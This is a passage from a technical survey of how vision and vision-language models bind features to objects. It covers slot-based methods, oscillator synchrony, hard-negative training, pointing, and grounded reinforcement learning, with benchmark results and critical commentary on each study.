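Patches of the same object tend to have similar vectors in such a network, even if their colours differ, so one slot can efficiently account for all of them. DINOSAUR did well on the scenes where Slot Attention had failed and was the first method of its kind to find objects in everyday photographs without supervision.

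A standard clustering algorithm applied directly to the pretrained patch vectors also beat the original Slot Attention on these scenes, so DINOSAUR's success depends partly on grouping that had already emerged in the pretrained network without a special module. Its masks on photographs are still rough. In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) measured the overlap between slot masks and outlined objects in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Overlap was 27% for a DINOSAUR built on DINOv2 and 35% for FT-DINOSAUR, a successor that also fine-tunes the pretrained network.

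### Object slots in reasoning puzzles

If binding failures cause bad reasoning, a network with slots should reason better. *Learning to reason over visual objects* (Mondal, Webb and Cohen, 2023) tested this on puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. The solver must work out the rules that govern the rows or columns and pick the missing picture from eight candidates, so guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

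The model extracts slots from the eight given pictures and one candidate, and passes them all to an ordinary transformer, which outputs a score for that candidate. It scores every candidate this way and picks the one with the highest score. Training combines the loss for choosing the wrong answer with a reconstruction loss that keeps the slots tied to objects.

Mondal and colleagues' model matched or beat the best earlier results on two established sets of puzzles, PGM and I-RAVEN, and on a new set that uses rendered 3D shapes. It had only a general bias towards objects, whereas several earlier models had the structure of the puzzles built in, for instance by comparing rows and columns explicitly. This is good evidence that slots are a useful starting point for reasoning, but it comes from a narrow setting. The training sets were large (PGM has 1.2 million training problems for each kind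 of test), and the pictures showed simple shapes that Slot Attention already separates well.

### The challenge from segmentation models

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that other methods have largely met the original goal of this research. Segmentation models, which outline every object in a picture, now work on images unlike those they trained on. On synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects, the best slot method's masks overlapped the true objects by 29.9%, compared with 63.8% for HQES, a segmentation model trained on about 151,000 images, and 69.7% for Meta's Segment Anything, trained on 11 million.

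An alternative to learning slots is to cut each object out of the picture and encode it separately. An encoder that receives only the red square can't give it the circle's colour. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this approach on classification tasks with misleading backgrounds, such as a water bird photographed on land. On the water bird task, CLIP was 83.6% accurate on the hardest group of images, compared with 92.1% when it used the best slot method's masks and 96.0% with HQES masks.

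Those gains depend on choosing the right cut-out to classify. Rubinstein and colleagues used the correct answer to choose it, so that they could measure what the masks alone could do. With a selection method that didn't use the answer, accuracy with HQES masks was 86.8% on one test, and on another, accuracy fell from 91.9% without masks to 88.6% with them. Finding objects was easier than choosing the relevant one. The tests also needed only one object per picture, so they don't show whether cut-outs would help with questions that relate several objects.

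Defenders of slots can object that the comparison is unfair because both segmentation models learned from outlined objects, while the slot methods learned without any. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that researchers need not avoid supervision when good outlines are available. That seems right if the goal is a working model. The objection has more force if the goal is to explain how an infant, or any system without labels, comes to see objects.

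Rubinstein and colleagues also complained that there was little evidence that object-centric methods learn from less data, which is one of the main promises of these methods. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) have since supplied some in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* They generated three synthetic worlds and kept 20% of the possible objects out of training, but each property of the held-out objects appeared in other objects that were used. One of the worlds, CLEVRTex, has 192 possible objects, each a combination of shape, size and material. They then trained a transformer to answer questions from either DINOv2's 256 patch tokens or seven slots that a DINOSAUR model had made from those tokens. The table shows accuracy on scenes made only of held-out objects.

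| Objects seen in training | Patch tokens, 2-layer transformer | Slots, 2-layer transformer | Patch tokens, 5-layer transformer | Slots, 5-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| 40% | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

Slots helped the smaller transformer by up to 12 points. With the larger one, patch tokens did better when training was diverse, and the two performed equally well when it wasn't. In the other two worlds, the differences were small, ranging from 3.5 points in favour of patch tokens to 1.6 in favour of slots. Slots also did better with fewer training images. In a world of scanned household objects, patch tokens overtook slots only with the full 40,000 images and the larger transformer.

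Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots generalise better whenever data, diversity or computation is limited. Their results support this, but the companies that train large VLMs are much less limited in all three. The study also shows that even perfect binding does not guarantee generalisation to unseen combinations of properties. An "oracle" transformer that received the true properties of every object answered almost every CLEVRTex question about held-out objects after training on 80% of the possible objects, but barely reached 80% accuracy after training on 20%.

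There is a similar theoretical result. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) prove that slot-based autoencoders will handle new combinations, but only if the decoder has a certain structure and the encoder and decoder remain consistent with each other on those combinations.

### Slots inside vision-language models

In 2026 two teams replaced the patch tokens in full VLMs with slots. Both otherwise followed the recipe of LLaVA, an open VLM. They froze the vision encoder, trained the adapter, and then trained the adapter and language model together on questions about images.

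Singh and colleagues compared eight slot encoders, each with seven slots, against DINOv2's 196 patch tokens. The table gives results with the language model Qwen2-7B. The "blind" model received random noise instead of an image. POPE consists of questions about whether an object is in the picture, and GQA consists of varied questions about photographs. In SugarCrepe, the model chooses between a correct caption and an incorrect one, such as a caption with swapped attributes. NaturalBench pairs images and questions so that a model that ignores the image will fail.

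| | Blind | Best slot encoder | Patch tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 65.1% | 82.7% | 83.3% |
| GQA | 40.3% | 58.3% | 61.8% |
| SugarCrepe | 53.3% | 83.2% | 88.1% |
| NaturalBench | 0.5% | 6.8% | 9.9% |

Seven slot vectors identify what is in a picture remarkably well. But although slots are meant to solve binding, they fall further behind on SugarCrepe and NaturalBench, the two tests that depend most on which attribute goes with which object.

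*Lost in the Slots* (Dev, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gap was due to the small number of slots by using up to 144 of them. Across three families of language models, patch tokens almost always scored higher than slots. Slots scored higher in a few cases on CV-Bench, a test of counting and spatial relations, mostly with the smallest language model. The gap was largest on RefCOCO, where the model has to locate an object from a description. With the language model Vicuna-7B, patch tokens scored 67.4 and the best slot encoder scored 45.1. Better language models raised scores more with patch tokens than with slots.

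Dev and colleagues also ran a control that helps explain why. They kept the region assigned to each slot but replaced the slot itself with the average of DINOv2's patch vectors in that region.

| Input to Vicuna-7B | MME | POPE | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patch tokens | 1,661 | 86.8% | 59.2% |
| 7 slots from DINOSAUR | 1,510 | 82.6% | 56.5% |
| Averages over the same 7 regions | 1,537 | 82.4% | 56.2% |
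| 7 slots from FT-DINOSAUR | 1,436 | 82.3% | 55.5% |
| Averages over the same 7 regions | 1,614 | 83.0% | 58.5% |
| 144 slots from FT-DINOSAUR | 1,453 | 83.2% | 56.9% |
| Averages over the same 144 regions | 1,600 | 84.1% | 58.7% |

They conclude that turning patches into slots destroys more information than reducing the number of vectors does alone. The results for FT-DINOSAUR support this, but those for DINOSAUR don't, because its slots did about as well as the averages. Unlike DINOSAUR, FT-DINOSAUR fine-tunes the pretrained encoder on COCO, whereas the averages come from the original DINOv2. Singh and colleagues suggest that training on such a small dataset makes the encoder less general. If so, the extra loss in FT-DINOSAUR comes from the fine-tuning rather than the competition between slots.

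The same table shows that better grouping helps. FT-DINOSAUR outlines objects more accurately than DINOSAUR, and averaging over its seven regions gave better answers than averaging over DINOSAUR's. Singh and colleagues had found almost no relation between a method's mask quality and its usefulness in a VLM, probably because the methods with better masks had worse vectors.

Slots are hard to scale for several reasons. A slot method divides the image before it is given a question, but "how many cars?" and "how many wheels?" need different divisions. Patch tokens don't fix a division in advance. Dev and colleagues found that the IsSameObject probe of Li and colleagues grouped patches more accurately from DINOv2's tokens than slots did, except that FT-DINOSAUR was better on large objects. The probe was trained on outlined objects and the slots were not, so this comparison favors the patch tokens.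 Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) also point out in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* that slot methods need stable features to reconstruct, which makes it difficult to keep improving the encoder while the slots are learning.

Slots may also lose the location information that VLMs use to look up objects. Dev and colleagues measured how well the language model's internal vectors reflected the position of the object in question. The correlation peaked at about 0.25 with patch tokens and stayed below 0.13 with slots. Both correlations are low, and the test used only 197 images, but the result fits the poor scores on RefCOCO.

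Patch tokens have weaknesses too, since irrelevant ones can distract the model. When Dev and colleagues used an object detector to black out everything a question didn't mention, two ordinary VLMs improved by 1 to 3 points on POPE and about 1 point on CV-Bench. Blacking out only the background tokens, after the encoder had processed the full picture, helped almost as much, so at least some of the distraction happens in the language model. The POPE gain may be partly an artefact, because half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, and if the detector finds nothing, the all-black picture reveals the answer. Still, the experiment suggests that object-centric methods could instead be used to select what the language model attends to, without compressing it first.

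### Binding by synchrony

Slots keep objects apart by giving each its own vector. Von der Malsburg's 1981 proposal needs no extra vectors, because the timing of activity shows which features belong together. An ordinary artificial unit can't do this because its single number represents a neuron's average activity and leaves out when the neuron fires.

The simplest remedy is to give each unit a phase, an angle between 0 and 360 degrees, as well as a strength. In the first of the two standard scenes, the units for red and square could have phase 0 while those for blue and circle have phase 180. In the second scene, blue and square would share a phase. All four units are equally active in both scenes, but their phases distinguish one scene from the other.

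A network also needs a way to reach those phases. Many designs borrow the Kuramoto model from physics, which describes how coupled oscillators such as flashing fireflies fall into step:

dφ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ_j K_ij sin(φ_j − φ_i)

Here φ_i is the phase of unit i, ω_i its natural speed, and K_ij the strength of its coupling to unit j. A positive K_ij pulls two phases together, and a negative K_ij pushes them to opposite sides of the circle. Suppose two units with the same natural speed start 60 degrees apart with K = 1. In a time step of 0.25, each moves 0.25 × sin 60° = 0.22 radians, or about 12 degrees, towards the other. This leaves a gap of about 35 degrees, which the next step reduces to about 19 degrees.

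If a single angle encodes which object a feature belongs to, eight objects spaced evenly around the circle are only 45 degrees apart, so a little noise could make them hard to distinguish. Rotating features, which Sindy Löwe and colleagues introduced in 2023, replace the angle with a direction in a space of several dimensions. The length of a unit's vector represents how strongly the feature is present, and the direction represents which object it belongs to. To move from toy images to photographs, Löwe and colleagues used features from a pretrained vision transformer, as DINOSAUR does.

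*Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024) introduces units called AKOrN that combine the two ideas. Each unit is a vector that rotates under a generalised form of the Kuramoto equation, and at each step, coupled units turn towards or away from one another. *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (2025) shows that the ordinary Kuramoto model is the simplest case of this scheme. The units fit into standard layers, including attention, so a designer can add them to an existing architecture. The AKOrN paper reports gains in finding objects without supervision and in reasoning problems, but on much smaller networks than today's VLMs.

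Synchrony still requires many units. A unit can have only one phase at a time, so a single "red" unit can't belong to both a red square and a red circle in the same scene. The network needs a red unit at each location, which a vision transformer already has in its patch tokens. The phases then group the locations that belong together, but a later stage must still collect each group's features. Nobody seems to have tested, inside a large VLM, whether synchrony groups locations better than the signal that large transformers learn anyway.

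### Changing what the network has to learn

Contrastive training gives CLIP little reason to record pairings, so a cheaper remedy than a new architecture is to supply one. A hard negative is a wrong caption that differs from the right one in a single detail, such as "a blue square and a red circle" for a picture of a red square and a blue circle. If i′ is the swapped version of caption i, the loss for image i becomes

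−log { exp(s_ii/τ) / [Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) + exp(s_ii′/τ)] }

A network that records only features gives the same image vector to two scenes that combine the same features differently, so it can't score the right caption higher in both. Its average loss over the two scenes is at least log 2, which equals the one bit of information missing from a feature list.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues popularised this method for CLIP. It raises scores on tests of swapped captions, but such captions often sound odd ("the pants are wearing the man"), so a model may learn to reject odd sentences without using the image.

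*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) tried to separate these effects in three open VLMs. The training set had 1,996 multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, colours, counts and parts, each with two hard negatives. The loss combined the ordinary term for the right answer with two terms that pushed that answer's score above the scores of the wrong ones. The trained models then answered new questions of the same kind, both with the real picture and with a plain grey one.

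LLaVA-1.5 improved from 48.5% to 51.1% with the picture, which was not statistically significant, and from 39.2% to 44.6% without it, so much of what it learned evidently came from the wording of the questions. LLaVA-NeXT improved more with the picture (53.0% to 59.8%) than without it (39.0% to 42.6%), and Idefics2 hardly changed. On the colour questions, which come closest to testing feature assignment, LLaVA-1.5 went from 73.3% to 72.4% and LLaVA-NeXT stayed at 79.0%.

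The training transferred to spatial questions from CV-Bench. Chodavarapu asked each question twice, swapping the order of the two options, because a model's score can rise or fall just from a change in which option it tends to pick when uncertain.

| Training questions | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| All four types | 60.8% | 85.9% | 69.8% |
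| Spatial only | 64.5% | 87.1% | 68.7% |
| All except spatial | 57.6% | 66.1% | 66.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the spatial questions, so the models learned something about spatial relations rather than a general skill of combining features. LLaVA-NeXT learned more than the words it was trained to answer with, since after training only on questions whose answer was left or right, it made about two thirds of the full gain on questions about above and below.

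The hard negatives themselves may have contributed nothing. LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3% when Chodavarapu trained it on the right answers alone and 51.5% with the full loss, which adds terms that compare right and wrong answers. These were mid-sized models with light fine-tuning, and the result is weak evidence about CLIP, which has to put a whole scene into one vector. For VLMs, though, it suggests that training on the right kind of question matters more than the contrast with wrong answers.

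Some researchers avoid hard negatives altogether. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) presents a training method centred on individual concepts, meant to improve how CLIP-like models handle combinations without making them worse at ordinary classification. In *Object-Centric Binding in Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining* (2025), Rim Assouel and colleagues use a module that splits the caption into objects and relations, represents the picture as slots, and matches the two object by object.

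The vectors from the Slot Attention example show why this should help. If CLIP added up all the features, the caption "a red square and a blue circle" would have the vector r + s + b + c, and it would score 4 with both the right picture and the one with swapped colours. Comparing each object in the caption with its best-matching slot gives the two pictures different scores. In the right picture, "red square" scores 2 with the slot r + s and "blue circle" scores 2 with b + c, for a total of 4. In the swapped picture, the slots are b + s and r + c, so each object matches only one feature and the total is 2.

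Assouel and colleagues report that their module improved CLIP-like models on scenes with several objects. The module addresses binding more directly than training on hard negatives does, because its score depends on the pairing. But its performance is limited by its slots, which still divide photographs imprecisely.

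## Whether models can be taught to examine objects one at a time

Researchers can teach a model to go through the objects in an image one by one without changing its architecture. One way to do this is pointing, in which the model writes out the coordinates of each object in turn before it answers. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues trained models to point and studied what changed inside them. They hypothesized that attending to one object at a time should remove the interference between objects that share features, which combines two of the competing accounts.

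### Overlapping codes and misdirected attention

The researchers first checked whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses a compositional code. They made images that each contained one coloured letter, using four colours, four letters and 81 positions. For each of the 16 combinations, they averaged the vectors of the patches that contained the letter, and then correlated every pair of averages. They compared the resulting 16-by-16 grid with two ideal patterns: a compositional one, in which objects that share a colour or a letter are partly similar, and a conjunctive one, in which any two different objects are unrelated. The model's grid correlated at r = 0.93 with the compositional pattern and r = 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

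A purely compositional code would also correlate at 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern, so that figure doesn't show that the code is partly conjunctive. The compositional pattern has a similarity of 1 for identical objects, ½ for objects that share one feature and 0 for the rest, while the conjunctive pattern has 1 for identical objects and 0 for all others. The two patterns correlate because both have a 1 for identical objects. LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.83 against 0.56) and Gemma 3 12B (0.62 against 0.46) also matched the compositional pattern better than the conjunctive one, though Gemma's fit was much looser.

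The researchers then gave Qwen2.5-VL search displays of 50 letters. One was the target, and the rest were distractors, divided about equally between letters that shared its colour, its shape or neither. The model's attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. Haputhanthri and colleagues take this as confirmation that interference in attention causes binding errors, but this analysis doesn't show that the model made more errors on images where its attention strayed more. Attending to objects that share one feature with the target can also be sensible, as it is for people who look for a colour first and then check shapes.

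### Search heads in a model that points

Molmo, a family of open VLMs from the Allen Institute for AI, learned to point from examples that list each object's coordinates. The examples don't specify where the model should attend, so it could in principle write correct coordinates without attending to one object at a time.

To find out what Molmo-7B does, Haputhanthri and colleagues asked it to count things in photographs and recorded its attention map A(x, y), the weight on each place in the image, while it wrote each point. They set every value at or below 90% of the map's maximum to zero and calculated the centre of what was left:

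x_c = Σ x·A(x, y) / Σ A(x, y), and likewise for y_c

In layer 19, this centre was closer to the coordinates that the model wrote than in any earlier or later layer. Because of the 90% cut-off, the calculation finds the peak of the attention and ignores any attention spread thinly over other objects. It therefore shows that the peak moves from object to object, but not how narrow the peak is.

To test whether attention determines the coordinates, the researchers picked two points, A and B, from the model's list. While the model was writing A, they replaced its attention map with the one from B. They measured how much this raised the model's score for B's coordinates relative to A's, much as Assouel and colleagues did for colours. The effect peaked sharply in layer 19, where attention and coordinates agreed best. A small set of attention heads in that layer, which the researchers call search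 heads, had most of the influence.

Similar heads appeared in Qwen2.5-VL, although that test used only 13 images. Stopping the strongest of these heads from attending to the image substantially reduced accuracy. Doing the same to random heads, or to those with the least influence, made little difference.

### The order and memory of the search

The researchers also tracked what Molmo did after a replacement. Suppose an image has ten objects that the model normally visits in a fixed order, with A third and B sixth. The table applies the behaviour they observed to this example.

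| Attention map replaced | Objects in the order the model points to them |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| At A's turn, with B's map | 1, 2, **6**, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| At B's turn, with A's map | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, **3**, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Both | 1, 2, **6**, 7, 8, **3**, 9, 10 |

When the attention jumped ahead, the model continued from there and never returned to the skipped objects. When it jumped back, the model repeated an object and then resumed where it had left off.

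Haputhanthri and colleagues infer that Molmo keeps a record of the objects it has already counted. But it could produce all the sequences in the table by tracking only the furthest object it had reached and always continuing with the next one. Gandikota and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3-VL tracks how far along a strip of panels it has got. A model that searched this way could not correct an early slip, so in the second row of the table it would count seven objects instead of ten.

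The researchers also trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL on lists in random order, where the furthest object reached doesn't show which objects remain. This version was no more accurate than the one trained on a fixed order, but swapping its attention maps disrupted it much less.

### Training models to point

Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether pointing prevents binding errors by fine-tuning two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained one to answer immediately and the other to write each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering.

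The first task was visual search among 50 coloured letters. Each of the 2,000 training images contained one target or none, and the targets came from six combinations of colour and letter. The test images used ten other combinations and contained between 1 and 50 copies of the target. Both versions were almost perfect with one target. Additional targets should make the task easier, but only the pointing version stayed accurate when there were more. The direct version had apparently learned some regularity of single-target images instead of learning to search.

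The pointing model stops when it reaches a target, so it lists fewer letters when there are more targets. If k of the 50 letters are targets in random places, it lists 51/(k + 1) letters on average, including the target it finds. That is 25.5 letters with one target, 4.6 with ten and one with fifty. The test with varying numbers of targets is therefore good evidence that the model searches, but weaker evidence that it binds correctly, because every image contained at least one target. A model that always answered "true" would have scored 100%. The binding error to look for is a false alarm, in which the model combines a blue F and a grey H into a blue H that isn't there, and only images without a target can show it.

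In the counting task, the models were trained on images with up to 10 objects and tested on images with 11 to 15. They were also trained on images with moderately diverse objects and tested on very diverse ones, or the reverse. The pointing version generalised well to larger counts and to a different level of diversity. The direct version's accuracy dropped to 0% on the larger counts.

That drop probably has little to do with binding. The direct version never gave an answer above 10 in training, so it may not have learned to output "12". The pointing version numbers its coordinates as it writes them, so after the twelfth object it only has to copy the last number. Pointing reduces counting to finding each object once, a skill that doesn't depend on how many there are.

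### Which part of pointing helps

A pointing model may do better partly because it writes more words before it answers, which gives it more computation. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested this explanation with several variants on Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots before the answer. In another, it described every object but wrote dots in place of the coordinates. In a third, it wrote each object's description before its coordinates. The original order, with the coordinates immediately before the description, gave the best results.

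This fits the lookup that Assouel and colleagues found, in which a model first works out a location and then reads the colour and shape there. A model that writes "cyan cloud" before settling on a location has to choose the features without a place to read them from. Instructions to point weren't enough on their own, since Qwen2.5-VL did very badly at counting when given the same instructions before fine-tuning.

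After training, Qwen2.5-VL attended more to the target in search displays and much less to the distractors. The researchers conclude that serial attention solves the binding problem for VLMs, but their experiments support this only under narrow conditions. The training used complete traces that a program generated from known object positions, and nobody has such traces for most questions about photographs. The search prompt also named the two letters and two colours that could appear, so the model only had to choose between two shapes and two colours for each object. The direct version usually received only the name of the target, although in the counting task it still did poorly with a longer prompt.

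Photographs were harder. The researchers fine-tuned models on 21,699 photographs of 1 to 10 objects and tested them on photographs of 11 to 15. The pointing version again did better on the larger counts, but both versions had trouble even with 10 or fewer. Objects in photographs overlap and vary in size, so a model can fail to find some of them. The researchers say that supervised traces are unlikely to be feasible for a broad range of tasks.

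### Drawing lines on the image

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, tried to make models examine an image in sequence without training. They drew three horizontal lines across the image, numbered the four bands from top to bottom, and told the model to scan the image in order. In the conference version, *Visual Structures Help Visual Reasoning*, they call the method VISER.

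They tested it on the kinds of scenes that Campbell and colleagues had used, and on photographs for some tasks. The table gives each model's results without and with the lines. Search is scored from 0 to 1, and the last two rows count errors, so lower is better there.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, flat shapes | 0.48 → 0.73 | 0.34 → 0.66 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.40 |
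| Search, 3D shapes | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.80 → 0.86 | 0.56 → 0.59 | 0.12 → 0.20 |
| Counting, flat shapes | 12.0% → 38.8% | 8.5% → 10.7% | 6.3% → 19.1% | 5.8% → 40.8% |
| Counting, 3D shapes | 15.0% → 31.0% | 17.3% → 22.0% | 14.0% → 36.4% | 8.5% → 26.7% |
| Counting, photographs | 29.8% → 35.7% | 2.1% → 6.4% | 29.2% → 31.7% | 18.9% → 17.3% |
| Spatial relations, flat shapes | 43.0% → 52.5% | 34.2% → 36.3% | 29.5% → 27.5% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
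| Spatial relations, 3D shapes | 64.0% → 68.5% | 72.5% → 76.5% | 55.0% → 58.5% | 78.0% → 82.5% |
| Spatial relations, photographs | 69.4% → 77.4% | 37.4% → 46.2% | 58.7% → 66.8% | 80.1% → 77.0% |
| Scene description errors, flat shapes | 1.94 → 1.62 | 3.01 → 2.20 | 3.65 → 4.39 | 8.12 → 7.39 |
| Scene description errors, 3D shapes | 7.91 → 7.98 | 9.45 → 8.39 | 9.78 → 10.84 | 11.76 → 10.84 |

The search score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy P when the target is present and its accuracy Q when it is absent, 2PQ/(P + Q). A model that always answers "absent" has P = 0 and scores 0, although it is right half the time. Llama 4 got almost exactly this result on flat shapes, and the lines didn't help. GPT-4o's gain was 0.25 in this score, though Izadi and colleagues describe it as 25% in accuracy.

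The lines helped in most cases, with the largest gains in search and counting. Scene description requires a model to match the right colour to every shape. On this task, GPT-4o made about a third of an error less per 2D scene and did no better on 3D scenes, while Llama 4 got worse on both. The scoring counts two errors for an omitted object and one for an object with the wrong colour or shape. If the lines mainly stopped models from skipping objects, that would explain why they helped less on the task that depends most on matching colours to shapes.

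With the lines, Qwen2.5-VL counted correctly on 45% of images with 12 flat shapes, 59% with 16 and 77% with 20, but on only 13% with 14 and 10% with 18. Since the lines make four bands, the model may have multiplied the count in one band by four, as if every band held the same number of objects. That would give the right answer only for multiples of four, and much of the rise from 5.8% to 40.8% would then be due to the choice of test images. GPT-4o's results don't show this pattern.

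The researchers tested GPT-4o on images divided by different kinds of lines. All of them improved search by similar amounts. The plain image scored 0.48, while columns scored 0.76, numbered rows 0.73, a grid 0.72 and unnumbered rows 0.70. Any division of the picture therefore seems to help a search, whether or not it suggests an order. For counting, numbering the rows made the most difference. Accuracy was 16.9% with the plain image, 19.1% with unnumbered rows and 31.6% with numbered rows. Numbered rows may help because the model can refer to each one in words and add up the counts.

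Telling the model to treat the picture as four rows helped less than drawing the lines. A prompt to think step by step also did worse than the lines on all four tasks. With the lines, Qwen2.5-VL counted flat shapes more accurately than Mulberry, a version of the same model that other researchers had fine-tuned for visual reasoning (41% against 15%).

### Cutting the image into pieces

Researchers had already tried the more drastic step of giving each object its own image. *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023), an early exploration of GPT-4V, reports that the model answered a Raven's Progressive Matrices puzzle more reliably when it received the panels as separate images.

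In *How Far Are We from Intelligent Visual Deductive Reasoning?*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V to describe the panels of visual reasoning puzzles. It produced what they call chimera descriptions, which combine elements of neighbouring panels. In one puzzle, it described an X inside a triangle, apparently mixing two adjacent panels. They call this a confounding error and distinguish it from a compounding error, in which the model copies a mistake from one description into the next. Describing the panels in sequence can make compounding errors worse, because each description depends on the text before it.

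They then gave GPT-4V the full puzzle together with a separate image of each panel. Its descriptions became more accurate, and its accuracy on 60 generated puzzles rose from 7.4% to 21.2%. Guessing would give 12.5%. On a puzzle they drew themselves, GPT-4V was right in two of ten attempts from the picture alone and in eight of ten when they added a correct description of every panel. On a harder puzzle, descriptions raised the score only from two to four. So misreading the panels explained much of the failure on the easier puzzle, but most of the difficulty on the harder one was working out the rule.

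The panels of a puzzle have known borders, but in an ordinary photograph someone or something would first have to find the objects.

### Rewarding answers that refer to places

Reinforcement learning could remove the need for hand-made traces. The model generates several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most of the work on visual reasoning uses a method called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group. An answer with reward r_i has the advantage

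A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

If two of four answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The reward can depend on the final answer alone, so it doesn't have to specify how the model reasons.

In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary GRPO doesn't lead a small model to examine images more carefully. On questions about spatial relations, Qwen2.5-VL-3B referred to 1.4 regions per question before training and 1.8 after. Their method, ViGoRL, requires each reasoning step to contain a thought and the coordinates of a point in the image.

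A model that never points can't be rewarded for pointing, so the researchers first train it on examples. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, tries many alternative reasoning steps for each of 1,500 questions, and the researchers keep the chains that reach the right answer. Some of these chains include a mistake and its correction. The small model learns to imitate about 30,000 such chains and then trains with GRPO, which rewards correct answers and validly formatted coordinates. The reward doesn't depend on whether the points are in the right place.

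The table shows accuracy on three tests of spatial reasoning. The models trained on questions from SAT-2 but not from the other two tests.

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | SAT-2 | BLINK | RoboSpatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 44.4% | 54.4% |
| Supervised training on answers | 58.3% | 46.4% | 62.3% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 50.0% | 46.5% | 69.7% |
| ViGoRL's procedure without coordinates | 58.7% | 45.4% | not reported |
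| ViGoRL | 62.9% | 48.5% | 67.1% |

The fourth row gives the best test of pointing because that model had the same example chains and reinforcement learning as ViGoRL, but without the coordinates. Pointing raised scores by about 4 points on SAT-2 and 3 on BLINK. ViGoRL beat ordinary GRPO by 13 points on SAT-2, but much of that gain must come from the example chains. Ordinary GRPO scored higher on RoboSpatial, though with only 228 questions the difference is well within the margin of error.

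Sarch and colleagues also trained a version that receives an enlarged crop of the image around each point it outputs. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 78.0% to 86.4% on V\*Bench, a test of finding small details in large photographs. Part of the gain must come from the extra resolution. The 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 74.2% to 79.1% with pointing alone, and to 81.2% with crops added.

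Training had made the model refer to more regions (3.5 per question), but the points it gave were often wrong. Twenty people judged whether the points matched the regions the model was describing, and 72.8% of the points did.

### Boxes instead of points

Two other teams published similar methods in the same month. *GRIT* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on only 20 questions to write the coordinates of boxes in its reasoning, though the model receives no further image. The training rewards correct answers, correct format and, on counting questions, a number of boxes equal to the true count. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 49.5% to 72.9% on one of the two sources of training questions and from 40.8% to 47.8% on the other.

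The boxes did affect what followed. When the researchers deleted them from the reasoning and let the model continue, its attention to the image fell. But a model can also write boxes without using them. In one of their examples, the model writes that a picture contains six zebras, lists seven boxes, which is the correct number, and then writes that the boxes are accurate without mentioning its earlier count. It gave a count before locating the animals, the reverse of the order that worked best for Haputhanthri and colleagues.

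In *Ground-R1* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the model chooses a region of the image, receives an enlarged crop of it and then answers. During training, the model tries four regions per question and two answers per region, and the reward again depends only on the answer and the format. The model therefore becomes more likely to choose regions that help it answer correctly, even though no one has labelled the right ones. Training on about 8,000 questions raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on twelve benchmarks from 72.5% to 81.7%. The largest gain, from 52.4% to 85.3%, was on identifying details of birds, where a close-up is useful.

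### Rewarding the right places

In all these methods, a model can earn the full reward with a correct answer even if its coordinates are misplaced. *H-GRPO* (2026) tries to fix this with a method that splits a question into sub-questions and rewards the final answer, the intermediate reasoning and the location of the evidence for each sub-question. The paper argues that training for correct answers alone may raise accuracy without making the reasoning depend more on the image.

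Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, tested the effect of such a reward directly. They started from 19,909 correct chains of reasoning and used a segmentation model, SAM 3, to outline the objects mentioned in them. From these they made three matching training sets, with points, with boxes and with neither, and used them to train Gemma 3 4B. Some versions then received an extra reward for the location. For boxes, it is the area that the model's boxes share with the true ones divided by the area that either covers. For points, it is

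F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of objects that have a point of their own, FP the number of surplus or misplaced points, and FN the number of objects without one. If a model writes six points for five birds and hits four different birds, then TP = 4, FP = 2 and FN = 1, so the reward is 8/11, or 0.73.

| Gemma 3 4B | TallyBench (counting) | CountQA (counting) | VSR (spatial) | EmbSpatial (spatial) |
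|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 9.9% | 56.7% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning without locations | 21.7% | 4.3% | 51.8% | 20.5% |
| Boxes, no reward for location | 37.2% | 10.7% | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| Boxes, reward for location | 38.8% | 11.2% | 68.1% | 59.9% |
| Points, no reward for location | 39.0% | 12.3% | 65.4% | 60.3% |
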